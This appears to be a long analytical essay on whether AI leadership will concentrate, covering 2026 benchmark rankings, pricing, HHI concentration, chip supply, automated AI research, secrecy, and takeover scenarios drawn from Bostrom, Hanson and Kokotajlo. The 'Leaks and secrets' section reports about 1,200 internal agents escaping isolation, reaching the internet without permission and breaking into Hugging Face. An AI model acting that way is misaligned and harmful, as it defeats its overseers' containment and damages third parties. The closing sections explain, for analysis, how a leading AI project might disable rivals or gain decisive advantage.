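First place therefore changed hands twice between the start of October and 18 November. All other developers had 50 points or fewer at the end of October, at least 15 points below Fable 5.2's score.

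The leading group also changes. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's best model, and no Google model was among the leaders. Two days later, Shao (2026) reported in Fortune that Google had repeatedly delayed its flagship model. Google rejoined the leaders on 30 September with Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 12 points more than the company's previous best, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Within eight weeks of Shao's article, Google was first. This is good evidence that a developer can fall behind and recover. It is weaker evidence that a newcomer could catch up, since Google has its own data centres and chips and one of the largest research budgets in the world.

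OpenAI had no equal for most of 2023, but in 2024 at least two other developers matched it. The research group Epoch AI lists the models that have held the record on its own scale of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 set the record on 14 March 2023 and kept it for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. By the end of September 2024 the record had passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, back to OpenAI, to Anthropic again and then to Google. Epoch's margins of error are wide. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, and GPT-4's score is uncertain by about four or five points either way, so it would be safer to say that Anthropic drew level.

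### How much do a few points matter?

Small leads on the index are fragile. Google's lead on 28 October was a single point, and by mid-November Artificial Analysis had raised its scores for both Carbon and Opus 5.5 by one point. Scores from different versions of the index must be compared with care. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model results, warns that such differences may come from changes in the tests as well as in the models. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had 50, 49 and 48 points in January, when the fourth version was new. In November the three were four points apart, but on different, harder tests.

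The amount of computation a customer pays for can affect scores more than the choice of developer. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is almost six times the gap between Anthropic and Google.

Other rankings have different winners. On Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Google's Carbon was first there in the week of 9–15 November and Meta's Muse Wonder was third, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Five of the top eight models were Anthropic's and none was OpenAI's. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), published on 26 November, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, despite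 poor results in software engineering. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each lead one of these three rankings, although the Arena votes came before GPT-6.2 Astra's release. All three may be poor guides for a buyer who needs a model for one job.

### How far behind are the followers?

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is currently about the same as the gap between China and the United States. On 27 October the best of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46 points, 12 fewer than the leader. Even that score overstates how well open models were doing, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights. The best models that anyone could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, had 32 points, 26 fewer than the leader and four fewer than Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

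How many months a model is behind depends on how fast the best scores are rising. OpenAI's best score rose by five points in the ten weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 2.2 points a month. Anthropic's rose by six points, using the revised scores, in at most eight weeks between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, or about 3.3 points a month. At those speeds, Kimi K3.1 Pro was four to five and a half months behind the frontier in late October, and the best downloadable models were eight months to a year behind.

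These lags are rough estimates, based on the assumptions that the frontier moved as quickly earlier in the year as in the autumn and that a point is as hard to gain at 35 as at 60. If progress was slower in the spring and summer, the true lags are longer.

The choice of tests affects the answer even more. On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by only three points. The gap is four times as wide on the new version, although no model got worse. One possible reason is that 60% of the new index relies on private questions or hidden answers, which developers can't train for. If trailing developers had tuned their models to public tests, the old index would have overstated those models' abilities. Or the new tests may cover work that trailing models do badly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which asks agents to carry out scientific research tasks on a computer,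 GPT-6 Astra passed 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34% and DeepSeek's model 13%. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was already part of the old index.

For everyday use the followers are much closer. The top Chinese model on Arena in mid-November, Moonshot's older Kimi K3, had 1,487 points to Carbon's 1,526. Arena uses the Elo system from chess, in which a difference of d points gives the stronger side an expected win rate of

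1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 39-point difference means voters would prefer the Chinese model's answer in about 44 of 100 comparisons. A pluralist can fairly say that good AI for ordinary purposes is already widely available. But a leader is more likely to gain power from difficult work, such as scientific research or weapons design, where the gap between models is wide.

The followers as a group are closer to the leader than they were in 2023. It took 352 days for anyone to match GPT-4 on Epoch's scale. In November 2026 the third-placed developer was one or two months behind the first on the same rough conversion, and a Chinese company was perhaps half a year behind. These lags may not stay this short once AI does most of the research, because the leader would then have the best researchers as well as the best product.

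### What do customers pay?

Several AI prices fell in the autumn of 2026, a sign that no firm has much market power. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic priced Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, 20% less than Opus 5 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Google priced Neon 25% below Carbon's standard price (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

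The price of a given level of ability fell much faster. GPT-6 Astra cost about $6.24 per task on the index. Ten weeks after its release, OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score for about 94 cents, or 15% of the cost. OpenAI undercut its own product, but it had little choice because Google and Anthropic were selling models of similar quality.

The best models, though, have become more expensive to use. Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task in late October, and its successor, Fable 5.2, costs $26.54. Neon scores only four points lower than Fable 5.2 and costs $6.44, about a quarter as much. OpenAI also raised its top price in September. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. November's 20% cut reversed only part of that rise.

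Fable 5.2 is expensive to use mainly because it generates so many tokens, a more ordinary explanation than monopoly pricing. It produced 275 million tokens in completing the index, while the median for comparable models was 73 million. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 per million tokens, the same prices OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra. Without knowing what those tokens cost Anthropic to produce, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the price is profit.

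Cheap AI isn't proof of healthy competition either. Google sold both Argon and Carbon at half price at launch. Such a discount can help a company win customers back from its rivals, but it can also help a rich company outlast poorer ones, which is how a price war ends in monopoly. The prices do rule out, at least for now, a leader that can ignore its competitors. The price gap between Fable 5.2 and Neon gives most customers a reason to try the cheaper model first. Kan and colleagues similarly observe that many tasks already aren't worth the cost of Fable 5.2.

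### A number for concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's market share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

The shares are in per cent, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of N equal firms scores 10,000/N. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A market split evenly between two firms scores 5,000, but one split 90% to 10% scores 8,200. American authorities' 2023 guidelines classify a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

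The formula gives a minimum HHI even without sales figures. The HHI is lowest when firms have equal shares, so in a market with N firms it is at least 10,000/N. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make all the sales of frontier models, the HHI is at least 3,333. With five developers, it would be at least 2,000, and getting below 1,800 would take six or more of similar size. The frontier is therefore highly concentrated by the American standard.

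Measured concentration depends on whether frontier models are treated as a market of their own. A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about parcel deliveries can choose from dozens of suppliers, including anyone who runs a downloaded model. A laboratory that wants an agent to design experiments has perhaps three to choose from. The HHI could easily be low in the first market and above 3,333 in the second.

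Another way to apply the HHI is to define each developer's share as the proportion of the Intelligence Index's nine tests on which it has the best model. This measures technical leadership rather than sales, but the figures are public and illustrate how the HHI works.

| Developer | Tests led on 27 October | Tests led on 28 October |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 4 |
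| Meta | 1 | 1 |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | 1 |
| **HHI** | **2,840** | **2,840** |

On 27 October, Anthropic led on four of nine tests (44.4%), OpenAI on two (22.2%), and the other three companies on one each (11.1%). Squaring these percentages and adding them gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 2,840. Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead on three tests that Anthropic or OpenAI had been winning. Google went from one first place to four and Anthropic fell from four to two, but the HHI stayed at 2,840.

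An industry whose leaders change places every month can therefore have the same HHI as one that the same firm leads for decades. This difference matters a great deal for the concentration argument, because step 2 says that the leader's advantage will last, though it may not matter much to a competition lawyer reviewing a merger. A high HHI with frequent changes at the top supports the prediction that a few firms will dominate, but counts against the prediction that only one will.

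### Chips and computing power

Concentration increases further down the supply chain. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells these machines. The market's HHI is 10,000, the same as in 2023.

TSMC uses those machines to manufacture chips for most of the companies that design them, so competing designers are less independent than they look. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs, and when it briefly ranked first, it showed that a developer can reach the top without depending on Nvidia. But TSMC makes Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. A new chip designer increases competition in design, but it also becomes another customer for the manufacturer.

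Among chip designers, Nvidia's position is strong but easier to challenge, because large developers can also use Google's chips or those that Amazon designs for its own data centres. If Nvidia sells more than half of all AI chips, its share alone adds at least 2,500 to the HHI, which makes the market highly concentrated no matter how many small competitors it has.

Some leading model developers rely on cloud companies, including rivals, for computing power and investment. Anthropic has bought computing power from Google and Amazon, and both have invested in it. In November, Anthropic took first place from Google, which partly owned and supplied it. OpenAI has a similar history with Microsoft. Counting three independent developers at the frontier therefore overstates their independence. If a cloud company kept its chips for itself, a developer without its own data centres could drop out of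 the leading group, however good its methods were.

### Models that rankings leave out

Public rankings cover only the models that developers choose to submit. The leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap between leaders and followers may be larger than the rankings show.

The published gap between the leader and a follower can be smaller than the real one, depending on how long each developer waits to publish. Suppose the leader improves by three points a month and keeps each new model to itself for three months, while the follower publishes at once. A published gap of 12 points then means a real gap of 21. If the follower also waits three months and improves at the same speed, the published gap is accurate again. Rankings mislead most when the leader starts holding models back for longer and its competitors do not, because the followers would then appear to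 outsiders to be catching up.

Companies also release models to varying degrees. When Carbon reached first place on the index, Google had made it available only to selected users. Anthropic limits access to some of Fable 5.1's abilities by having an older, weaker Opus model answer requests that set off a safety check. These substitute answers made up about 4% of the output when Artificial Analysis tested the system. Anthropic's own staff do not necessarily face the same restrictions, and a customer working on a sensitive subject such as computer security may get much less capability than the headline score suggests.

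Holding models back also slows followers that rely on distillation, but an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. A developer that needs revenue to pay for its next data centre can't wait long while competitors release a new model every few weeks. Google released four in seven weeks. As long as the race stays this close, commercial pressure probably keeps the gap between unreleased and public models to months rather than years.

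### Rivals under one government

Pluralists can point out that three strong companies are very different from one. Each has lost the lead at some time since 2023, and each has had to cut prices. An employee, customer or investor who objects to one company's conduct can go to another, and no developer can set terms for the rest.

Those facts could still alarm someone worried about concentration, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are all American. American developers led eight of the nine tests on 27 October, and a Chinese developer led the other. Counting by country instead of by company raises the HHI from 2,840 to 8,025. A single law, export ban or emergency order from Washington could bind every developer at the frontier at once, and competition between them would not protect against it.

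The two sides have different outcomes in mind. The evidence from 2026 is strong against one dominant firm but much weaker against one dominant state. Outside the United States, the main alternative is Chinese models, which are perhaps four to six months behind American ones for a customer willing to rely on Moonshot's own service. In late October, the best model a government could download and run on its own machines, beyond the reach of Washington or Beijing, was less capable than Claude Haiku 5.5.

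## Does a lead in AI research grow or shrink?

In late 2026 the leading AI developers were only weeks or months apart. Step 2 of the concentration argument is that the leader's advantage will last or grow anyway. The main reason to believe this is that AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner. But its competitors also have good models and learn from whatever the leader publishes, sells or fails to keep secret.

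### The research feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces still better systems. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

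If AI could do all of this work, the size of the workforce would depend on chips instead of hiring. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

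More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use the growth law

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where λ is how strongly extra labour speeds up discovery and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1.

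Estimates from three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9, though in two of the three the margin of error extends below 1. Averaging the three gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

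The 17-month figure depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, which is hard to believe. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how λ could instead be below 1, because researchers working in parallel repeat one another's work. If λ is 0.8 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 28 months. Chan and colleagues also warn that r itself may be too high, because the historical data come from years when computing power was growing quickly and may have caused some of the progress.

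The loop already exists but is probably too weak to sustain acceleration on its own. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that, for acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability scale would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9%, and rising. At that strength, each improvement leads to another about 60% as large, and so on, for a total of about two and a half times the original improvement. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' figures, which describe what would happen after full automation.

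The best evidence from inside a developer comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which spent three months studying research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research. This doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away, because OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on AI, and the order of the leading developers wouldn't change if they all doubled their speed.

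### Scarce chips for experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and faster thinking by AI does not in itself create more of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other development work. A developer with millions of automated researchers could therefore have them waiting for the same chips.

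How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the answer in two ways. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were good substitutes, so automated research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with frontier models, the two were strong complements, so ten times as many researchers would achieve little without more chips.

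The speed-up at Anthropic counts against the most pessimistic version of this bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that extra research labour had roughly doubled the pace of progress even though computing power was growing no faster than before. He still thinks a shortage of chips could slow progress later, and that whether an accelerating loop occurs "could go either way". Even without such a loop, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

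For the concentration argument, having more chips can matter more than automating research first. In Chan and colleagues' model, a developer with twice the leader's chips runs twice as many automated researchers and progresses 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times as fast from the same starting point. If it automated its research six months after the leader, it would reach the tenfold pace about 12 months after the leader automated, while the leader would need 17 months. A follower with half the leader's chips would need 45 months after automating its own research. The advantage of having more chips is larger if experiments also need them.

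Automated research is already expensive. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that by the end of August, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most were each using more than $7,000 worth of internal coding agents a day, up from about $1,000 at the start of the summer. At that rate, a year's use would cost about $2.5 million per researcher. Small developers might be unable to pay for automated research even if they could copy the method.

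### A lag in time and a gap in capability

When people say that one developer is six months behind another, they are describing a lag in time. What the leader can do that the follower can't depends on the gap in capability. If capability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind on the same path, the gap is

2^(L/D).

The lag can stay the same for years while the gap grows enormously.

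| Capability doubles every | Gap at a 3-month lag | Gap at a 6-month lag | Gap at a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4× | 2× | 4× |
| 3.6 months | 1.8× | 3.2× | 10× |
| 1 month | 8× | 64× | 4,096× |

The middle row uses METR's latest measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A follower six months behind would manage about 8.5 hours, so the leader's horizon would be about 3.2 times as long. When horizons were doubling every seven months, as they did before 2024, the same lag made the leader's horizon only 1.8 times as long.

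In the table, progress is fast but steady. If it accelerates, the gap widens even between two developers with equal chips and methods. The next table applies Chan and colleagues' central estimates to a leader that has fully automated its research and a follower that does so three or six months later.

| Months since the leader automated | Gap at a 3-month lag | Gap at a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
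| 6 | 1.7× | 2.6× |
| 12 | 2.5× | 4.9× |
| 17 | 10× | 35× |

Neither developer makes a mistake or loses access to anything, and the follower is never more than six months behind. If research becomes ten times faster, the follower has to cut its time lag to a tenth to keep the gap constant. The last row is the least reliable, because the same equation gives infinite software quality two months later. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible, since physical and mathematical limits must eventually bring r below 1.

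When progress slows, the gap shrinks again as the follower passes through the stages the leader has already completed. This could happen early. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits further progress. If training involves two steps that use equal resources and AI eliminates the resources needed for one, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. A leader whose spurt ends after six months would have its largest advantage for a few months, and then competitors would start catching up.

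### Why task length is not power

A developer whose models handle tasks 3.2 times as long is not 3.2 times as powerful, and task length isn't even a uniform measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

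The time horizons of individual models are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) finds that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, changes the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the gap, which depends on the doubling time, is more reliable than the horizons. If the doubling time were off by 10% either way, a six-month lag would mean a gap of 2.9 to 3.6 times.

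Real research is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If real research ability doubles more slowly than METR's measure, a given time lag behind the leader means a smaller gap in ability.

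Models are weakest where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by separating the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that affect the economy. A leader could improve quickly in the narrow abilities while gaining little in the broad ones. But a small gap in the length of tasks that models can complete could matter a great deal if it spans an important threshold, for instance if only the leader's model can break into a well-defended computer network.

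### Do leaders or followers try harder?

The calculations above treat each developer's effort as fixed. In practice, a leader may relax once it is well ahead, and a follower may give up or spend more. *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) studies two firms that continually spend money to shift the gap between them in their own favour, while chance also pushes it back and forth. Its main result is that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined profits.

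This happens without any cooperation. Let πL(g) and πF(g) be the profits that the leader and the follower can expect when the gap is g. The leader gains πL(g+1) − πL(g) if the gap widens by one step, and the follower loses πF(g) − πF(g+1). The leader therefore has more at stake when

πL(g+1) + πF(g+1) > πL(g) + πF(g),

which says that combined profits are higher with the wider gap. Two made-up markets show how it can go either way.

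| Market | Profits with a small gap (leader, follower) | Profits with a large gap (leader, follower) | Who has more at stake | The gap tends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most customers want the best model | $6bn, $1bn | $9bn, $0 | The leader, with $3bn to gain against $1bn | Widen |
| Many customers prefer the follower's model for some tasks | $6bn, $4bn | $7bn, $1bn | The follower, with $3bn to lose against $1bn | Close |

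Budd, Harris and Vickers found other influences on the gap, including the cost of the contest. If a close race is very expensive for both firms, the gap also tends to move towards a size at which competing costs less.

AI developers with similar models have been cutting prices, which makes a close race less profitable and favours a widening gap. Differences in what customers need have the opposite effect. Among governments, the follower probably has more at stake, because a country that fears domination by a rival would lose far more from a wide gap than the rival would gain. The follower should therefore be willing to spend heavily to catch up. However, the model assumes that the follower can buy the effort it wants, and money won't help much if export controls keep it from buying chips.

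A follower may also drop out. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a tiny lead can make a follower quit if the follower cannot jump ahead, because the leader can always respond and win. If the follower might leapfrog the leader before the leader can respond, both keep competing. Google's recovery in autumn 2026 suggests that leapfrogging is still possible in AI, at least for a company of Google's size. A secretive leader with automated research would be harder to leapfrog, because rivals would not know what to beat.

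Imitation also changes the leader's incentives. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues assume that a follower automatically learns the leader's previous step whenever the leader takes a new one. The gap can then never exceed one step, so a firm that is ahead has no reason to do further research. AI leaders do keep researching, so they must expect to keep at least some of their discoveries to themselves for a while.

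### Leaks and secrets

Know-how has usually spread quickly in AI. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing its training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained it. Knowing that such a model could work may have helped, since a follower that knows which approach succeeded doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's failed attempts.

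People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Both companies have their headquarters in California, which does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Some knowledge leaves illegally. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres.

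Public resources have also improved along with private ones. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes his study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Anyone can use those datasets, so followers benefited from that part of the progress without having to steal secrets. But the study could not include data that companies kept private.

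Developers are already trying to limit what competitors learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind them. Secrecy that protects a lead also makes it harder for governments and the public to find out how large the lead is.

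Automation could make secrets easier to keep. Competitors can't hire away an AI system running in the leader's data centre as they could a human researcher, and a spy has fewer people to approach if only a few dozen employees understand the latest work. A leader that keeps its best model in-house also stops competitors from training on the model's outputs or paying to use it for their own research.

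On the other hand, a thief who copied an automated researcher would get far more than the plans one employee could take, because anyone with enough chips could use the stolen model to continue the research. AI workers may also leak secrets themselves. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which the company had meant to keep isolated during a test, coordinated with one another, reached the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were not reported to have leaked research secrets, but a company that cannot reliably contain its agents cannot be sure that they won't.

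A simple calculation shows how much secrecy could matter. Suppose the leader's own research doubles its capability every 3.6 months, while the follower's would take six months. Suppose too that the follower closes 10% of the gap each month by copying, measured on a logarithmic scale. The gap settles at

e^((a − b)/κ),

where a and b are the two monthly growth rates and κ is the rate of copying. With these invented numbers it is about 2.2 times, even though the leader's research is permanently faster. If secrecy cuts copying to 2% a month, the gap grows to about seven times after two years and eventually approaches 47 times. A faster leader pulls away indefinitely only if copying stops altogether or research keeps speeding up.

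Copying would also have to keep up with faster research. If a follower always needs four months to reproduce a discovery, the leader would be 2.2 times as capable at METR's current doubling time and 16 times as capable if capability doubled monthly. The gap stays constant only if the follower's AI speeds up copying as much as the leader's AI speeds up invention. A competitor with nearly equal models could plausibly manage this, since copying is usually easier than inventing. A country without advanced AI is much less likely to, because its engineers would be studying the leader's products at human speed. Copying is therefore more likely to preserve a small group of leaders than to help others join it.

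### How soon and how sharply?

In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel said he no longer thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2024 models could barely solve school competition problems, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

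Patel argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, whereas AI developers mostly want methods that measurably work, and a computer can test thousands of candidate methods. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because models learn to score well without gaining the ability people wanted. Patel replied that developers already have useful measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. His answer is convincing for making training more efficient, but less so for the judgement tasks on which METR's models did badly.

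Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about the feedback loop. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself fast enough, on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data, to make about ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027.

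The value of the same lead varies widely across these forecasts. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took a little over six years.

| Forecast | Speed compared with before | What a three-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1× | 3 months of progress |
| Davidson, if full automation brings no further acceleration | 2–3× | 6–9 months |
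| Patel | About 6× | About 18 months |
| The explosion to which Erdil gives 10–20% | About 20× | About 5 years |

A lead now lasts until a competitor's next release. If Patel is right, such a lead could briefly be worth more than the difference between two generations of models. If Erdil's median is right, followers have many years to copy, and money and chips will probably matter more than who automated research first. But a 10–20% chance of a lead worth five years is too large for a pluralist to ignore, and Erdil himself agrees that a plan is needed.

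The date also affects who would benefit. If full automation comes in 2027, the winner will probably be one of today's leading developers, whichever is ahead then. By 2040 their ranking could have changed many times, and the company that gains most from automated research may not exist yet.

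## Could a leader turn its lead into control over everyone else?

Step 3 of the concentration argument is that a developer or country with a lasting lead in AI can turn it into power over others. To do this, the leader has to use its model to gain weapons, wealth or political authority before its competitors catch up.

### How long must a lead last?

In *Decisive strategic advantage*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human ability to far beyond it. To find a typical head start, he looks at six technologies that the Cold War superpowers considered strategically important. The runner-up was about one month behind in human spaceflight, four months in satellites and in intercontinental missiles, 36 months in fusion bombs, 49 months in fission bombs and 60 months in missiles with several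 independently aimed warheads.

Bostrom concludes that two projects are very unlikely to go through takeoff at the same time if it takes minutes or days. If it takes decades, several probably will. A takeoff of months or years could go either way.

Two AI projects can have overlapping takeoffs and still end up far apart in capability. In Bostrom's example, takeoff from human level to superintelligence takes a year, and the leader starts six months before its competitor. An AI takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point after which its own work drives most of its improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore has a superintelligence three months before the competitor reaches the crossover, and could use that time to disable the competing project.

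The length of the first stage makes no difference to this result. If the two stages last P and S months and the lead is L months, the leader finishes at month P + S and the follower reaches the crossover at month L + P. The leader finishes first whenever

L > S.

The top three developers were only one or two months apart in November 2026, so one of them could gain this kind of advantage over the others only if the final stage took less time than that. The United States was about four to six months ahead of China, so it could gain the advantage over China even if the final stage took somewhat longer. But a follower that hasn't reached the crossover still has its army, factories and money, so the example works only if a superintelligence can overcome those within a few months.

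### Is a sudden jump plausible?

Hanson doubts that one project could get so far ahead so quickly. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage from Hanson's book describing the scenario Hanson rejects. In that scenario, a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources discovers a much better design for AI. Its system quickly finds further improvements, and within days or months it is better at innovation or theft than everyone else combined. Hanson compares this to a comic-book supervillain plot. He points out that the rest of the world also has AI systems, and is innovating and guarding against theft.

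Hanson lists 15 reasons for doubt. Some come from the history of AI, where high-level design had made only a modest difference to performance in 60 years of research, and better hardware seemed to be behind most improvements in algorithms. Others are about intelligence itself. He thinks a brain resembles a city or an economy, in which a mass of useful detail matters more than the overall plan. He also thinks humans beat other primates mainly by sharing what they learned. If he is right, a team could not make an AI better at everything by improving a single part of it.

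The historical reasons look weaker than they did in 2016. All the leading language models use one design, the transformer, and Anthropic's co-founder credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress. But Hanson's expectation that progress would come in many modest steps has held up fairly well. The leading developers have improved their models through frequent releases, and so far none has made a discovery that the others could not match within months.

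Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a leader doesn't need to out-innovate the rest of the world, because every project can use its own discoveries and whatever others publish. Suppose a leader makes ten discoveries a month and keeps them secret, while each of nine competitors makes eight and publishes them all. The competitors together make 72 discoveries a month, but the leader can use all of those plus its own ten, while each competitor can use only the 72.

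This stops working if the competitors share secrets with one another but not with the leader. Kokotajlo expected such coalitions to be difficult, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. That was a better reason in 2019 than it is now. Once AI systems do most of the research, two companies could combine their best researchers by copying files.

Hanson's objections are also aimed at a project that starts out tiny. They give strong reason to doubt that a small company could take over the world in a few weeks, but much less reason to doubt that a country could if it already produced a quarter of the world's output and grew faster than the others for a decade.

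### The military route

Weapons are the most direct way to turn technology into domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage as well as an economic one.

Kokotajlo tries to estimate how large a lead a project would need to take control over everyone else. He argues that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane would easily beat opponents built 30 years before it. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast as it did in the industrial revolution, 30 years of progress would take between three years and about four months. Kokotajlo gives at least a 30% chance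 that some project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world, though he adds that he is not a historian.

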